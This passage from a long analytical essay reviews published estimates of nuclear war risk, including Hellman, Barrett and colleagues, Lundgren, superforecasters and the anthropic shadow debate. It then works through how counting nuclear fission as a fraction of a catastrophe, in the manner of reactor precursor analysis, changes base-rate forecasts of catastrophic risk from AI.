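One way to bring in such evidence is to divide the path to war into steps and estimate each one. In 2008 Hellman did this for a single path, a crisis over Cuba:

annual hazard = rate of initiating events × chance that one becomes a crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use leads to full-scale war

Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains where the numbers came from. He found three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American missile defence system in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis, so he gave the second step a one-in-three chance. There are no historical cases of the last two steps, and Hellman gave each a range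 of 10% to 50%. The resulting probability ranges from 0.02% a year (0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1) to 0.5% a year (0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5). Hellman compared this with living among 200 to 5,000 modern nuclear power stations, each with less than a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure in any year.

He called the range a lower bound because it leaves out every other path to war. That holds only if his ranges for the last two steps are right. Baum and colleagues add that he should also have used ranges for the first two steps, because with slightly different luck there might have been one initiating event or five. Choosing Cuba also involves some hindsight. Somebody in 1949 listing likely places for a superpower crisis would probably have left it out, and choosing a place because a crisis happened there makes such crises look more common. Hellman's formula gives a probability of 0.06% to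 0.09% a year if we use the figures suggested earlier for October 1962, a 6% to 9% chance of nuclear use and a 50% chance that use leads to full-scale war.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a different path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. They followed an alarm up the American chain of warning conferences and assumed that the Russian system worked much the same way. They used American data on alarms from 1977 to 1983. For steps with little or no data they used ranges, and they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from them.

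The median result was a 0.9% chance of war a year, and 90% of the results lay between 0.02% and 7%. The mean was 2%, because a few combinations of values gave very high risks. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. The median also fell from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would leave more time to check a warning.

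The estimate is weakest at its last step, a leader's decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching at once. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from a submarine, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the rocket in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. For steps like this, Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability as equally likely, the assumption behind Laplace's rule. With one case and no launch, that gives an average launch probability of one in three, though nothing in the record suggests that a president would launch that often.

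A rough calculation for one country shows how much this step matters. The United States had six threat assessment conferences in the seven years of data, or 0.86 a year. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied, about 3% of possible threats rose to that level. If 3% of those conferences reached the president, a false alarm would get that far about once in 40 years. The risk would then be about 0.8% a year if the chance of launching were one in three, and 0.05% if it were one in 50. We can't tell from counts of false alarms which chance is more realistic, though historians and psychologists may have views on it.

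Barrett and colleagues also found that cutting the number of false alarms in the model reduced the risk by less than one would expect. With fewer alarms on record, each one looks more likely to lead to war, as in the simple calculation with *k*. They checked their results against the absence of war since 1975, but 37 years without war rule out only rates above about 8% a year, at 95% confidence.

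Lundgren tried to cover the whole Cold War. Besides the 14.3% for crises such as Cuba, he estimated the risk from mishaps and the risk that a conventional world war would turn nuclear. For mishaps, he started from a list of 20 by Alan Phillips, who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, and assumed the Soviet side had had about as many. He gave a mishap a weight of 1 during a crisis and 0.5 in calmer times. A warning of missile attack got a weight of 5, because leaders would have had 15 minutes or less to respond. The weights added up to 100. Lundgren counted one mishap, the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983, as an alarm mistaken for a real attack. From this he estimated that each unit of weight carried a 1.4% chance of such a mistake, and that mishaps had a 34.9% chance of causing a nuclear war over the 44 years he studied.

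That figure depends heavily on how he classified the 1983 alarm. Petrov reported it as false, but Lundgren still counted it as a mistake by the Soviet command, since Petrov was supposed to pass it on as real. Without that mistake, the risk from mishaps falls from 34.9% to 14.6%. The lower figure is better, because there is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow believed the alarm. Removing Able Archer lowers the risk only to 33.2%, because with fewer harmless incidents on record, the remaining ones look more dangerous.

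For the third route, Lundgren used the two world wars to estimate how often such wars would start without nuclear weapons, then adjusted for deterrence. He put the chance of a nuclear war beginning this way at about 19%. All three routes together gave 60.9%, or 2.1% a year, including crises that could have happened but did not. Counting only the crises and mishaps that did occur, he got 44.3%, or 1.3% a year. If the 1983 alarm doesn't count as a mistake, that falls to about 27%, or 0.7% a year. When he halved or doubled each of ten assumptions at once, the 60.9% total ranged from 16.4% to 94.7%.

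One of Lundgren's comparisons is useful even if one doubts his totals. He estimated a 14.1% chance of nuclear war in October 1962, but 36.9% if a similar crisis had happened after 1976, when he assumes both sides were prepared to launch on warning. In the 1980s Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott had estimated about 50% for a 30-day crisis, based on American false alarms. The exact figures are doubtful, but the two most dangerous conditions of the Cold War, a severe crisis and a readiness to fire within minutes, never fully coincided. The Cuban crisis, the worst of the Cold War, came before launch on warning was an established option, and the worst false alarms came when no comparable crisis was under way.

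### Forecasts and newer estimates

By 2020 Hellman had come to prefer a simpler argument. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he estimated the annual chance of full-scale war to the nearest power of ten by elimination. He ruled out 10% because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without such a war. He thought 0.1% was too low because it implied that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. That left 1%, which he took to mean anything from 0.3% to 3%.

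Hellman's argument against a 10% annual risk of nuclear war is sound, but he has only an intuition against 0.1%. Sixty years without nuclear war are 94% likely at a risk of 0.1% a year and 55% likely at 1%, so the record slightly favours the lower figure. Hellman informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority shared his view of both extremes, which shows that the intuition is common.

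Hellman raised his estimate sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. He wrote in October 2022 that the world had been playing Russian roulette about once every 15 years, and was now playing it once for every year of the war. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk rises from about 1% a year to 17%. The next three years passed without nuclear use, but there was a 58% chance of that even at 17% a year, so it is only weak evidence against his estimate.

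Spencer Graves (2019) based his estimate on only two incidents, the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet satellite alarm. He estimated how often such incidents happen and how likely each would be to end in war if repeated, and got an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years. When a critic called this speculation, Graves replied that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the risk as negligible, which he thought was itself an unrealistic speculation.

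Other researchers have asked people to forecast the risk directly. The 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for its forecasts about AI also covered nuclear war. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. These medians were a 0.5% chance by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100 that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction by 2100. In 2024 the institute published *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey of nuclear experts about the chance of a smaller disaster, one that kills more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert put the chance at about 5%, and the median superforecaster at about 1%.

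| Source | Outcome | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war of any origin | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American–Russian war from a false alarm | 0.9% (median), 2% (mean) |
| Lundgren | Any nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1% |
| Graves | Nuclear war from two kinds of incident | 0.3% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.2% |
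| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dead | 0.05% |

The estimates in this table differ partly because they cover different outcomes. If 30% to 40% of nuclear wars would kill a tenth of humanity, as suggested earlier for the Cold War, the superforecasters' 0.05% implies a chance of nuclear war of about 0.15% a year, which is still less than a tenth of Lundgren's figure. The superforecasters were also forecasting a different period, with smaller arsenals. Starting assumptions matter too. In the higher estimates, much of the risk comes from steps that have never happened, to which a neutral prior assigns a high probability simply for lack of data. Superforecasters can treat such a step as very unlikely, but they may be wrong to do so, since nobody has tested their skill over 78 years.

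### Luck or working safeguards

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same incidents. The Chatham House report concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", because on several occasions individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying the rules. Pelopidas later developed this view, arguing that scholars who know how a crisis ended give too much credit to the people supposedly controlling it. Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. He credited cautious leaders and effective safeguards.

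Both luck and safeguards kept most near-launches from becoming launches. Petrov was on duty by chance on the night of the Soviet satellite alarm, but several other checks would also have had to fail before a launch. Lewis and Tertrais could agree on every fact about that night and still disagree about how well those checks would have worked.

The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War does little by itself to settle whether the safeguards worked or the world was lucky. Suppose the risk of nuclear war over the whole period was 10% if the safeguards worked and 60%, about Lundgren's figure, if the world was lucky. A forecaster who thinks the two views equally likely starts with an average risk of 35%. The chance of peace was 90% on the first view and 40% on the second, so after learning that there was no war, the forecaster should give the first view a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or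 69%. This lowers the average risk to 25%, but still leaves a 31% probability that the world was lucky.

Better evidence would show what would have happened if an accidental detail had been different. Armed forces could run realistic drills in which warning officers do not know that the attack is simulated. It mattered little that Petrov was the one on duty if 19 out of 20 officers in his position called the alarm false, but it mattered a great deal if only one in three did. The drills would have to stop well short of anyone who could launch a weapon, so they would test only the lower steps.

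Records of how alarms spread would also help. If safeguards work, each level of command should stop most of the alarms that reach it, independently of the level below. American records from 1979 and 1980 fit this pattern, but nobody has published comparable figures for the Soviet Union. Evidence that Petrov's superiors had already dismissed the alarm would support Tertrais, while evidence that they had woken Andropov would support Lewis and Pelopidas.

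The available evidence suggests that luck mattered more in 1962 than in 1979 and 1980. The outcome on B-59 depended on how a few exhausted men behaved, while American officers could check the later warnings against independent sensors. Tertrais is persuasive about most American false alarms, but less so about the Cuban missile crisis.

### The survivorship effect

Another reason to be cautious about treating peace as evidence is that nobody would be looking at the record if a nuclear war had killed everybody. People can examine only histories in which observers survived, and such histories may look safer than the world really was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this survivorship effect in 2010 and called it "anthropic shadow". Baum and colleagues cite their argument as one reason to think that the risk of nuclear war is higher than its history suggests.

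The argument is easiest to see with extinction. If a thousand planets like Earth each had a 20% chance of a war that kills everyone, about 800 would survive, compared with about 100 if the chance were 90%. In either case, all the survivors would find no such war in their history, so that history couldn't help them tell a low risk from a high one. Ćirković and colleagues showed that the underestimate of a disaster's risk gets worse as the disaster becomes more likely to leave no observers.

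The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that people should use all their evidence, including the fact that they exist. A high risk of extinction makes it less likely that anyone on a given planet is alive to look at the record. Being alive is therefore evidence that the risk was low, and once people take it into account there is no bias left to correct. A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie supports this. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner should conclude that they probably meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if they had killed him.

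A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that, if there are enough inhabited planets, some will survive however high the risk is, and that the people on them learn from their survival only that their planet was lucky. Whether this reasoning is right depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have debated for decades without agreeing.

For nuclear war the dispute matters much less, because a war would probably have left survivors. James Scouras, in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, likewise classes nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. Survivors would have known very well that a war had happened. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that the Cold War carried a risk *r* of nuclear war and that a war would have left a share *s* of the population alive. Consider a person picked at random from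 everyone alive afterwards, across all the ways the Cold War might have gone. The chance that this person finds no war in the record is

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *rs*).

The table applies this to the forecaster who started out undecided between risks of 10% and 60%:

| Share alive after a war | Chance of finding no war if the risk was 10% | Chance if it was 60% | Resulting average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
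| 100% (no survivorship effect) | 90% | 40% | 25% |
| 80% | 92% | 45% | 27% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% | 29% |
| 15% | 98% | 82% | 33% |
| 0% (extinction) | 100% | 100% | 35% |

If Thomas is right, the answer is 25% in every row. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, the answer depends on how many people would have survived a nuclear war. If a third of nuclear wars would have killed half of humanity and the rest only a small share, an average of a little over 80% of people would be alive afterward, and the estimate would rise from 25% to about 27%. The 15% row is the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, and it would apply only if every nuclear war were that bad. A war could also have kept the population low for generations, which would justify using a share somewhat below 80%, but even 50% raises the estimate only to 29%. The effect can cancel what a forecaster learned from the absence of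 war, but it can't raise the estimate above the forecaster's initial 35%.

The fact that many people alive today would never have been born if there had been a nuclear war in 1962 does not make the effect any stronger. Most of them would also never have been born if Kennedy had lost the 1960 election, because small changes alter who meets whom and when they have children. Nobody thinks this prevents historians from judging how close that election was.

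### Weighing each incident separately

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by estimating the danger of each incident from the steps that remained and combining the results. The number of entries then matters little, because trivial incidents add little risk. The survivorship effect also matters less, because the method relies on the details of the incidents and not on the absence of war. The figures below are judgments about the chance of any nuclear use, including use against a country without nuclear weapons.

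| Incident | Chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 7.5% |
| Berlin crisis, 1961 | 1.5% |
| Able Archer, 1983 | 1% |
| Middle East war, 1973 | 0.5% |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | 0.5% |
| American false alarms, 1979 and 1980 | 0.2% |
| All other incidents, known and unknown | 5% |

The figure for Cuba is the midpoint of the earlier range of 6% to 9%. Berlin comes next because officials drew up a detailed plan for a first strike on 1,077 targets. Kennedy considered the plan but chose instead to have an official reveal how far ahead the American arsenal was. In 1973 the United States raised its alert level to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt, but Baum and colleagues found no intention to use nuclear weapons. The last row covers the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises, when American leaders discussed using nuclear weapons against China. It also covers the 1969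 border conflict, when Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they used nuclear weapons against China, and allows for incidents that governments have never disclosed.

If each figure already allows for the others, the chance of getting through all of them without nuclear use is 0.925 × 0.985 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.998 × 0.95, or about 85%. That leaves about a 15% chance of at least one use of nuclear weapons between 1949 and 1991, or 0.4% a year. Halving every figure lowers the 15% to 8%, and doubling them raises it to 29%. If half of these cases would have grown into a full-scale war, the chance of such a war was about 8%, or 0.2% a year. The chance of escalation might have been lower than half for an attack on China before it had nuclear weapons. It would have been higher for a launch on a false alarm, because a leader who believed that hundreds of missiles were on the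 way would probably have fired hundreds back.

These results are far below Lundgren's 60.9% and the 2% a year from the simple calculation, and close to Graves's estimate. The Cuban missile crisis accounts for about half of the total, whereas leaving out the satellite alarm and all the American false alarms would lower it by less than one percentage point. New evidence about what Soviet officers in and around Cuba would have done in October 1962 could therefore change the estimate more than the discovery of another dozen false alarms caused by faulty computer chips.

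## How the estimate changes when fission is added

None of the economists' 24 technologies caused a global catastrophe, which puts the estimated risk from AI at 3.8% by Laplace's rule and 2.0% with the Jeffreys prior. Nuclear fission would be the 25th technology, and its effect on the estimate depends on what outcome a forecaster records for it. The calculations below are a worked example, not a published estimate.

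A strict count adds fission as a technology that caused no catastrophe, because no nuclear war happened. With 0 catastrophes in 25 technologies, Laplace's rule gives 1/27, or 3.7%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/26, or 1.9%. Both figures are slightly lower than without fission.

At the other extreme, a forecaster could record fission as a full catastrophe, which gives 2/27 (7.4%) and 1.5/26 (5.8%). Fission has not caused one, but these figures are upper limits. Adding fission to this list can't raise the estimate above 7.4%, however dangerous the Cold War was.

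### Counting fission as a fraction

A forecaster who dislikes both answers can count fission as part of a catastrophe, in proportion to how likely one was:

1. Choose an annual hazard of nuclear war. Hellman's 2020 estimate was about 1%.
2. Find the chance of at least one war in the 42 years from 1949 to 1991. The chance of getting through one year is 99%, so the chance of getting through all 42 is 0.99^42, or 66%. That leaves a 34% chance of war.
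3. Multiply by the share of wars that would have become global catastrophes. Half is a reasonable round figure, since it lies between the 30% to 40% suggested earlier for any nuclear war and the 60% to 80% for a full-scale one. Half of 34% is 17%, so fission counts as 0.17 of a catastrophe.
4. Put 0.17 into the formulas. Laplace's rule gives 1.17/27, or 4.3%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.67/26, or 2.6%.

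A hazard of 0.1% a year is closer to what superforecasters' answers imply. At that rate, the chance of war over 42 years is 1 − 0.999^42, or about 4%. Half of that is 0.02, so the estimates are 1.02/27, or 3.8%, and 0.52/26, or 2.0%. To one decimal place, these are the same as the estimates for the list without fission.

A new entry raises the estimate only if its fraction is larger than the estimate from the existing list, which here is 0.038 or 0.020. Including fission therefore makes AI look riskier only if fission was more dangerous than the formula's existing estimate for a typical technology.

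| How fission counts | Fraction | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | none | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Harmless | 0 | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Hazard of 0.1% a year | 0.02 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Each incident judged separately | 0.05 | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Hazard of 1% a year | 0.17 | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Lundgren's 60.9% chance of war | 0.30 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Full catastrophe | 1 | 7.4% | 5.8% |

The fraction of 0.05 is the 15% chance of nuclear use, estimated earlier by judging the Cold War's incidents one at a time, multiplied by an assumed chance of about one third that nuclear use would have become a global catastrophe. It is the best-supported fraction in the table because it relies on what happened in each incident. Using it raises the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

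### The same calculation with a shorter list

Freitas-Groff counted nine categories of threatening inventions. Nuclear weapons fit the rule for that list, so the calculation assumes they are already among the nine. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate is 5.0% (0.5/10) if fission counts as harmless, 6.7% (0.67/10) if it counts as 0.17 of a catastrophe, and 15% (1.5/10) if it counts as a whole one.

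Freitas-Groff was estimating the chance of extinction, for which fission's fraction is close to zero, so that estimate stays at about 5.0%. The last two figures, including the 6.7%, apply only to a forecaster who uses the same nine categories to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe.

The next table compares four possible classes, using the Jeffreys prior for each. The last row includes only nuclear and biological weapons, the two entries that clearly passed the stricter rule about destructive capacity.

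| Class | Entries | Fission harmless | Fission as 0.17 | Fission as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Economists' list plus fission | 25 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 6.7% | 15% |
| Nuclear and biological weapons | 2 | 17% | 22% | 50% |

Counting fission as 0.17 instead of 0 raises every estimate by about a third, because the numerator goes from 0.5 to 0.67 whatever the length of the list. Moving from the economists' list to the nine categories multiplies the estimate by 2.6. Evidence that the right fraction was 0.17 and not 0.05 would therefore change the estimate less than removing technologies such as the wheel and the printing press from the list. Fission has a larger effect than the change of list only if it counts as a whole catastrophe, which triples the estimate.

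This is a reason both to choose the class carefully and to distrust the results. The shorter lists give higher estimates mainly because they are short. With two entries and no catastrophes, the Jeffreys prior gives 17% and Laplace's rule gives 25%.

### Whether a fraction is an observation

A critic can object to counting 0.17 of a catastrophe, because Laplace's rule is meant for trials that either end in the event or don't. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the rule in the ordinary way, with whole numbers of failures, to estimate how often a sensor fails to detect an intruder. The sensors in its example fail 0, 1 and 2 times. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same chance of failure.

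The arithmetic supports the critic. The 4.3% from Laplace's rule is the average of the estimate with a full catastrophe and the estimate with none, weighted by 17% and 83%:

0.17 × 7.4% + 0.83 × 3.7% = 4.3%.

This would be the right answer for someone who did not know how the Cold War ended and thought there was a 17% chance that it had ended in catastrophe. We know that it did not, so if we take the formula literally, the correct entry for fission is 0, however close the near-launches came.

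Counting fission as a fraction of a catastrophe can also count the starting assumption twice. Applied to 42 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a 2.3% chance of war each year, or 62% over the whole period, and fission counts as 0.31. The estimate for AI rises to 4.9%, although the calculation includes no near-launches. The increase comes entirely from the imaginary war that Laplace's rule adds to the record.

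### Fractional accidents in reactor safety

Despite this objection, engineers have counted near-misses as fractions of accidents for more than 40 years. In March 1979, about a third of a reactor's fuel core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That summer, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to look for precursors, events that could have been steps towards such an accident. One aim, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004), was to find out how close other reactors had come to a similar accident.

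*Board Notification* (Purple, 1982) summarized the first results for the boards that licensed reactors. Analysts had screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. For each precursor, they estimated the chance that it would have led to severe core damage.

Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011), in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, show how this worked for a reactor called Dresden 1, in Illinois. Three of its four sensors for low water level failed, so the reactor would not have shut down automatically when it needed to. The dangerous condition lasted 360 hours. Analysts expected the kind of incident in which the sensors would matter 0.56 times a year, which makes a 2.3% chance in 360 hours. The core would then have been damaged if the operator missed the low water level (a 0.5% chance), or noticed it but the emergency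 cooling failed (also 0.5%). The result is

0.023 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.000229.

It would take more than 4,000 such incidents to equal one accident.

From all 169 precursors, the analysts estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Three Mile Island, where the damage actually happened, accounted for about half of the total. The NRC official who introduced the study admitted that the method was "subject to various interpretations" because it mixed observed events with general failure rates. The director of the centre that carried out the work wondered whether anyone in early 1979 could have said whether to expect such an accident every 4 years or every 100.

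Sattison reports that the estimated accident rate fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1969–1979 to 0.16 in 1980–1981. Precursors had not become rarer, but each one was less likely to lead to an accident, which Sattison attributes to better equipment and extra safeguards. A plain count of precursors would have missed this change, which is a good reason to weigh near-launches individually instead of counting them.

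Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, later refined the method by developing a Bayesian way to estimate the rate of core damage from precursors. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, describe precursor analysis as a hybrid of observation and probability. On that description, the critic is right that a fraction is partly a model's output, but safety regulators use such fractions anyway because severe accidents happen too rarely for a simple count to give a reliable rate.

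Nuclear war is much harder to treat this way. *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that nuclear power has hundreds of analysed precursors and more mature risk models than most sectors. Engineers can test a valve a thousand times, but they have no comparable data on what a submarine captain or a president would do after a nuclear explosion. The fraction for fission therefore depends on judgment at the steps that matter most.

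The precedent also has a narrower purpose. Cooke and colleagues write that precursor analysis works on "a population of similar systems", and the NRC used near-misses at reactors to estimate the risk from reactors. By analogy, near-launches belong in an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Averaging them with the steam engine and the printing press to estimate the risk from AI is a much larger extrapolation.

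### How much technologies differ

A defender of fractional counting can concede that no fraction of a catastrophe occurred and still argue that near-launches are evidence of how risky one technology was, and therefore of how much technologies differ in risk.

Suppose that each of the 25 technologies had a 0.7% chance of causing a global catastrophe. Now suppose instead that fission had a 17% chance and the other 24 had none. The average risk is 0.7% in both cases, and the chance of no catastrophe is almost the same, at 84% and 83%, so the absence of a catastrophe gives almost no reason to favor one case over the other. The near-launches favor the second case, because they are what one would expect if fission was unusually dangerous, and nothing like them happened with writing or the water wheel. The second case is exaggerated, but it is probably closer to the truth.

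If all technologies carry about the same risk, 0.7% is a sensible starting estimate for AI. If they differ as much as in the second history, AI's risk might be close to zero or close to 17%, and 0.7% matches neither. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009), a French paper on industrial safety equipment, describes the same problem with failure databases. Engineers who use them assume that their own equipment resembles the equipment in the records. When the recorded equipment varies widely, its failures are not repeated trials of one thing, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to any particular device.

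A forecaster could still defend the average by saying that nobody knows where AI falls. That would be right if AI were a technology drawn at random from the list. But people know a good deal about AI already, including that serious scientists think it could kill a large part of humanity, which nobody ever thought about the three-masted ship. The forecaster should use that knowledge and estimate how likely AI is to be as dangerous as fission:

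| Chance that AI is as dangerous as fission | Risk if fission counts as 0.05 | Risk if fission counts as 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 15% |

The table is based on the assumptions that AI is otherwise harmless and can't be more dangerous than fission, either of which could be wrong. Even so, the judgment about AI affects its results more than the fraction does. Moving the judgment from 10% to 90% multiplies the risk by nine, while moving the fraction from 0.05 to 0.17 multiplies it by about three.

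The defence therefore succeeds, but it weakens the original argument. Near-launches are a good reason to think fission was dangerous, but also to stop treating 25 very different technologies as repeated trials of the same thing, which both formulas require.

### Near-misses with other technologies

If near-misses count against fission, a fair forecaster has to look for them in other technologies too. Biological weapons may have had one in 1971, when smallpox infected ten people in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and killed three. A Soviet general said decades later that a weapons test had caused the outbreak. The authorities contained it by closing off the city and vaccinating tens of thousands of people. Biotechnology, which is on the economists' list, may also have had one. A strain of influenza that had vanished in the 1950s returned in 1977, probably because of a laboratory accident or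 a vaccine trial, and killed an estimated 700,000 people. It would have had to kill about 600 times as many to be a global catastrophe, so its fraction should be very small.

If each of the 24 technologies other than fission had near-misses that counted as 0.01 of a catastrophe, together they would add 0.24, more than fission's 0.17. The total would be 0.41, so Laplace's rule would give 1.41/27, or 5.2%, and the Jeffreys prior 0.91/26, or 3.5%. In practice, most of the 24 would count as zero, because it is hard to think of any accident with bronze or the railway that could have killed a tenth of humanity. The search for near-misses can focus on the few technologies capable of killing that many people.

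Some forecasters may raise the fairness objection to make fission look less exceptional. But as long as the formulas stay the same, a wider search for near-misses can only raise the estimate for AI, because no near-miss counts as less than zero. The estimate could fall only if the search were thorough enough that forecasters no longer needed the imaginary catastrophe in Laplace's rule. With fission at 0.17 and the other 24 technologies at 0.01 each, the plain average is 0.41/25, or 1.6%.

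Such a search would be difficult because the number of recorded near-misses depends on who has to report them. American law requires nuclear power stations to report safety failures, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute", since inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* has a public database of every precursor it has identified. Records are less complete elsewhere. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), Tjerk van der Schaaf describes "blind spots" in reporting systems that leave many kinds of near-miss unrecorded. The Soviet government kept the Aralsk outbreak secret, and most people outside the country first heard of it in 2002.

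After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Cooke and colleagues proposed extending precursor analysis to a second industry, offshore drilling. Between 1971 and 2006, drillers had reported 126 blowouts, or uncontrolled escapes of oil and gas. None was nearly as severe as Deepwater Horizon, but some of the same things had gone wrong. Problems with the cement that seals a well, for example, featured in 46% of the blowouts after 1991, up from 26% before, and BP's investigators later listed a cement failure first among the causes of the 2010 disaster. The proposal shows that near-misses outside the nuclear industry can be informative, but the evidence is uneven. Drilling companies kept equipment test results on site until an inspector visited, whereas nuclear plants reported failures when they happened.

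Comparing whole technologies would also require a common measure. Ayoub and colleagues built simplified reactor models to compare incidents at different plants on the same scale. The equivalent measure for technologies is the chance that an incident would have escalated to kill a tenth of humanity. By that measure, a chemical leak that kills thousands may count for less than a smallpox leak that kills three. If biological weapons counted as 0.05 of a catastrophe, for instance, the estimate for the nine threatening categories would rise from 6.7% to 7.2%.
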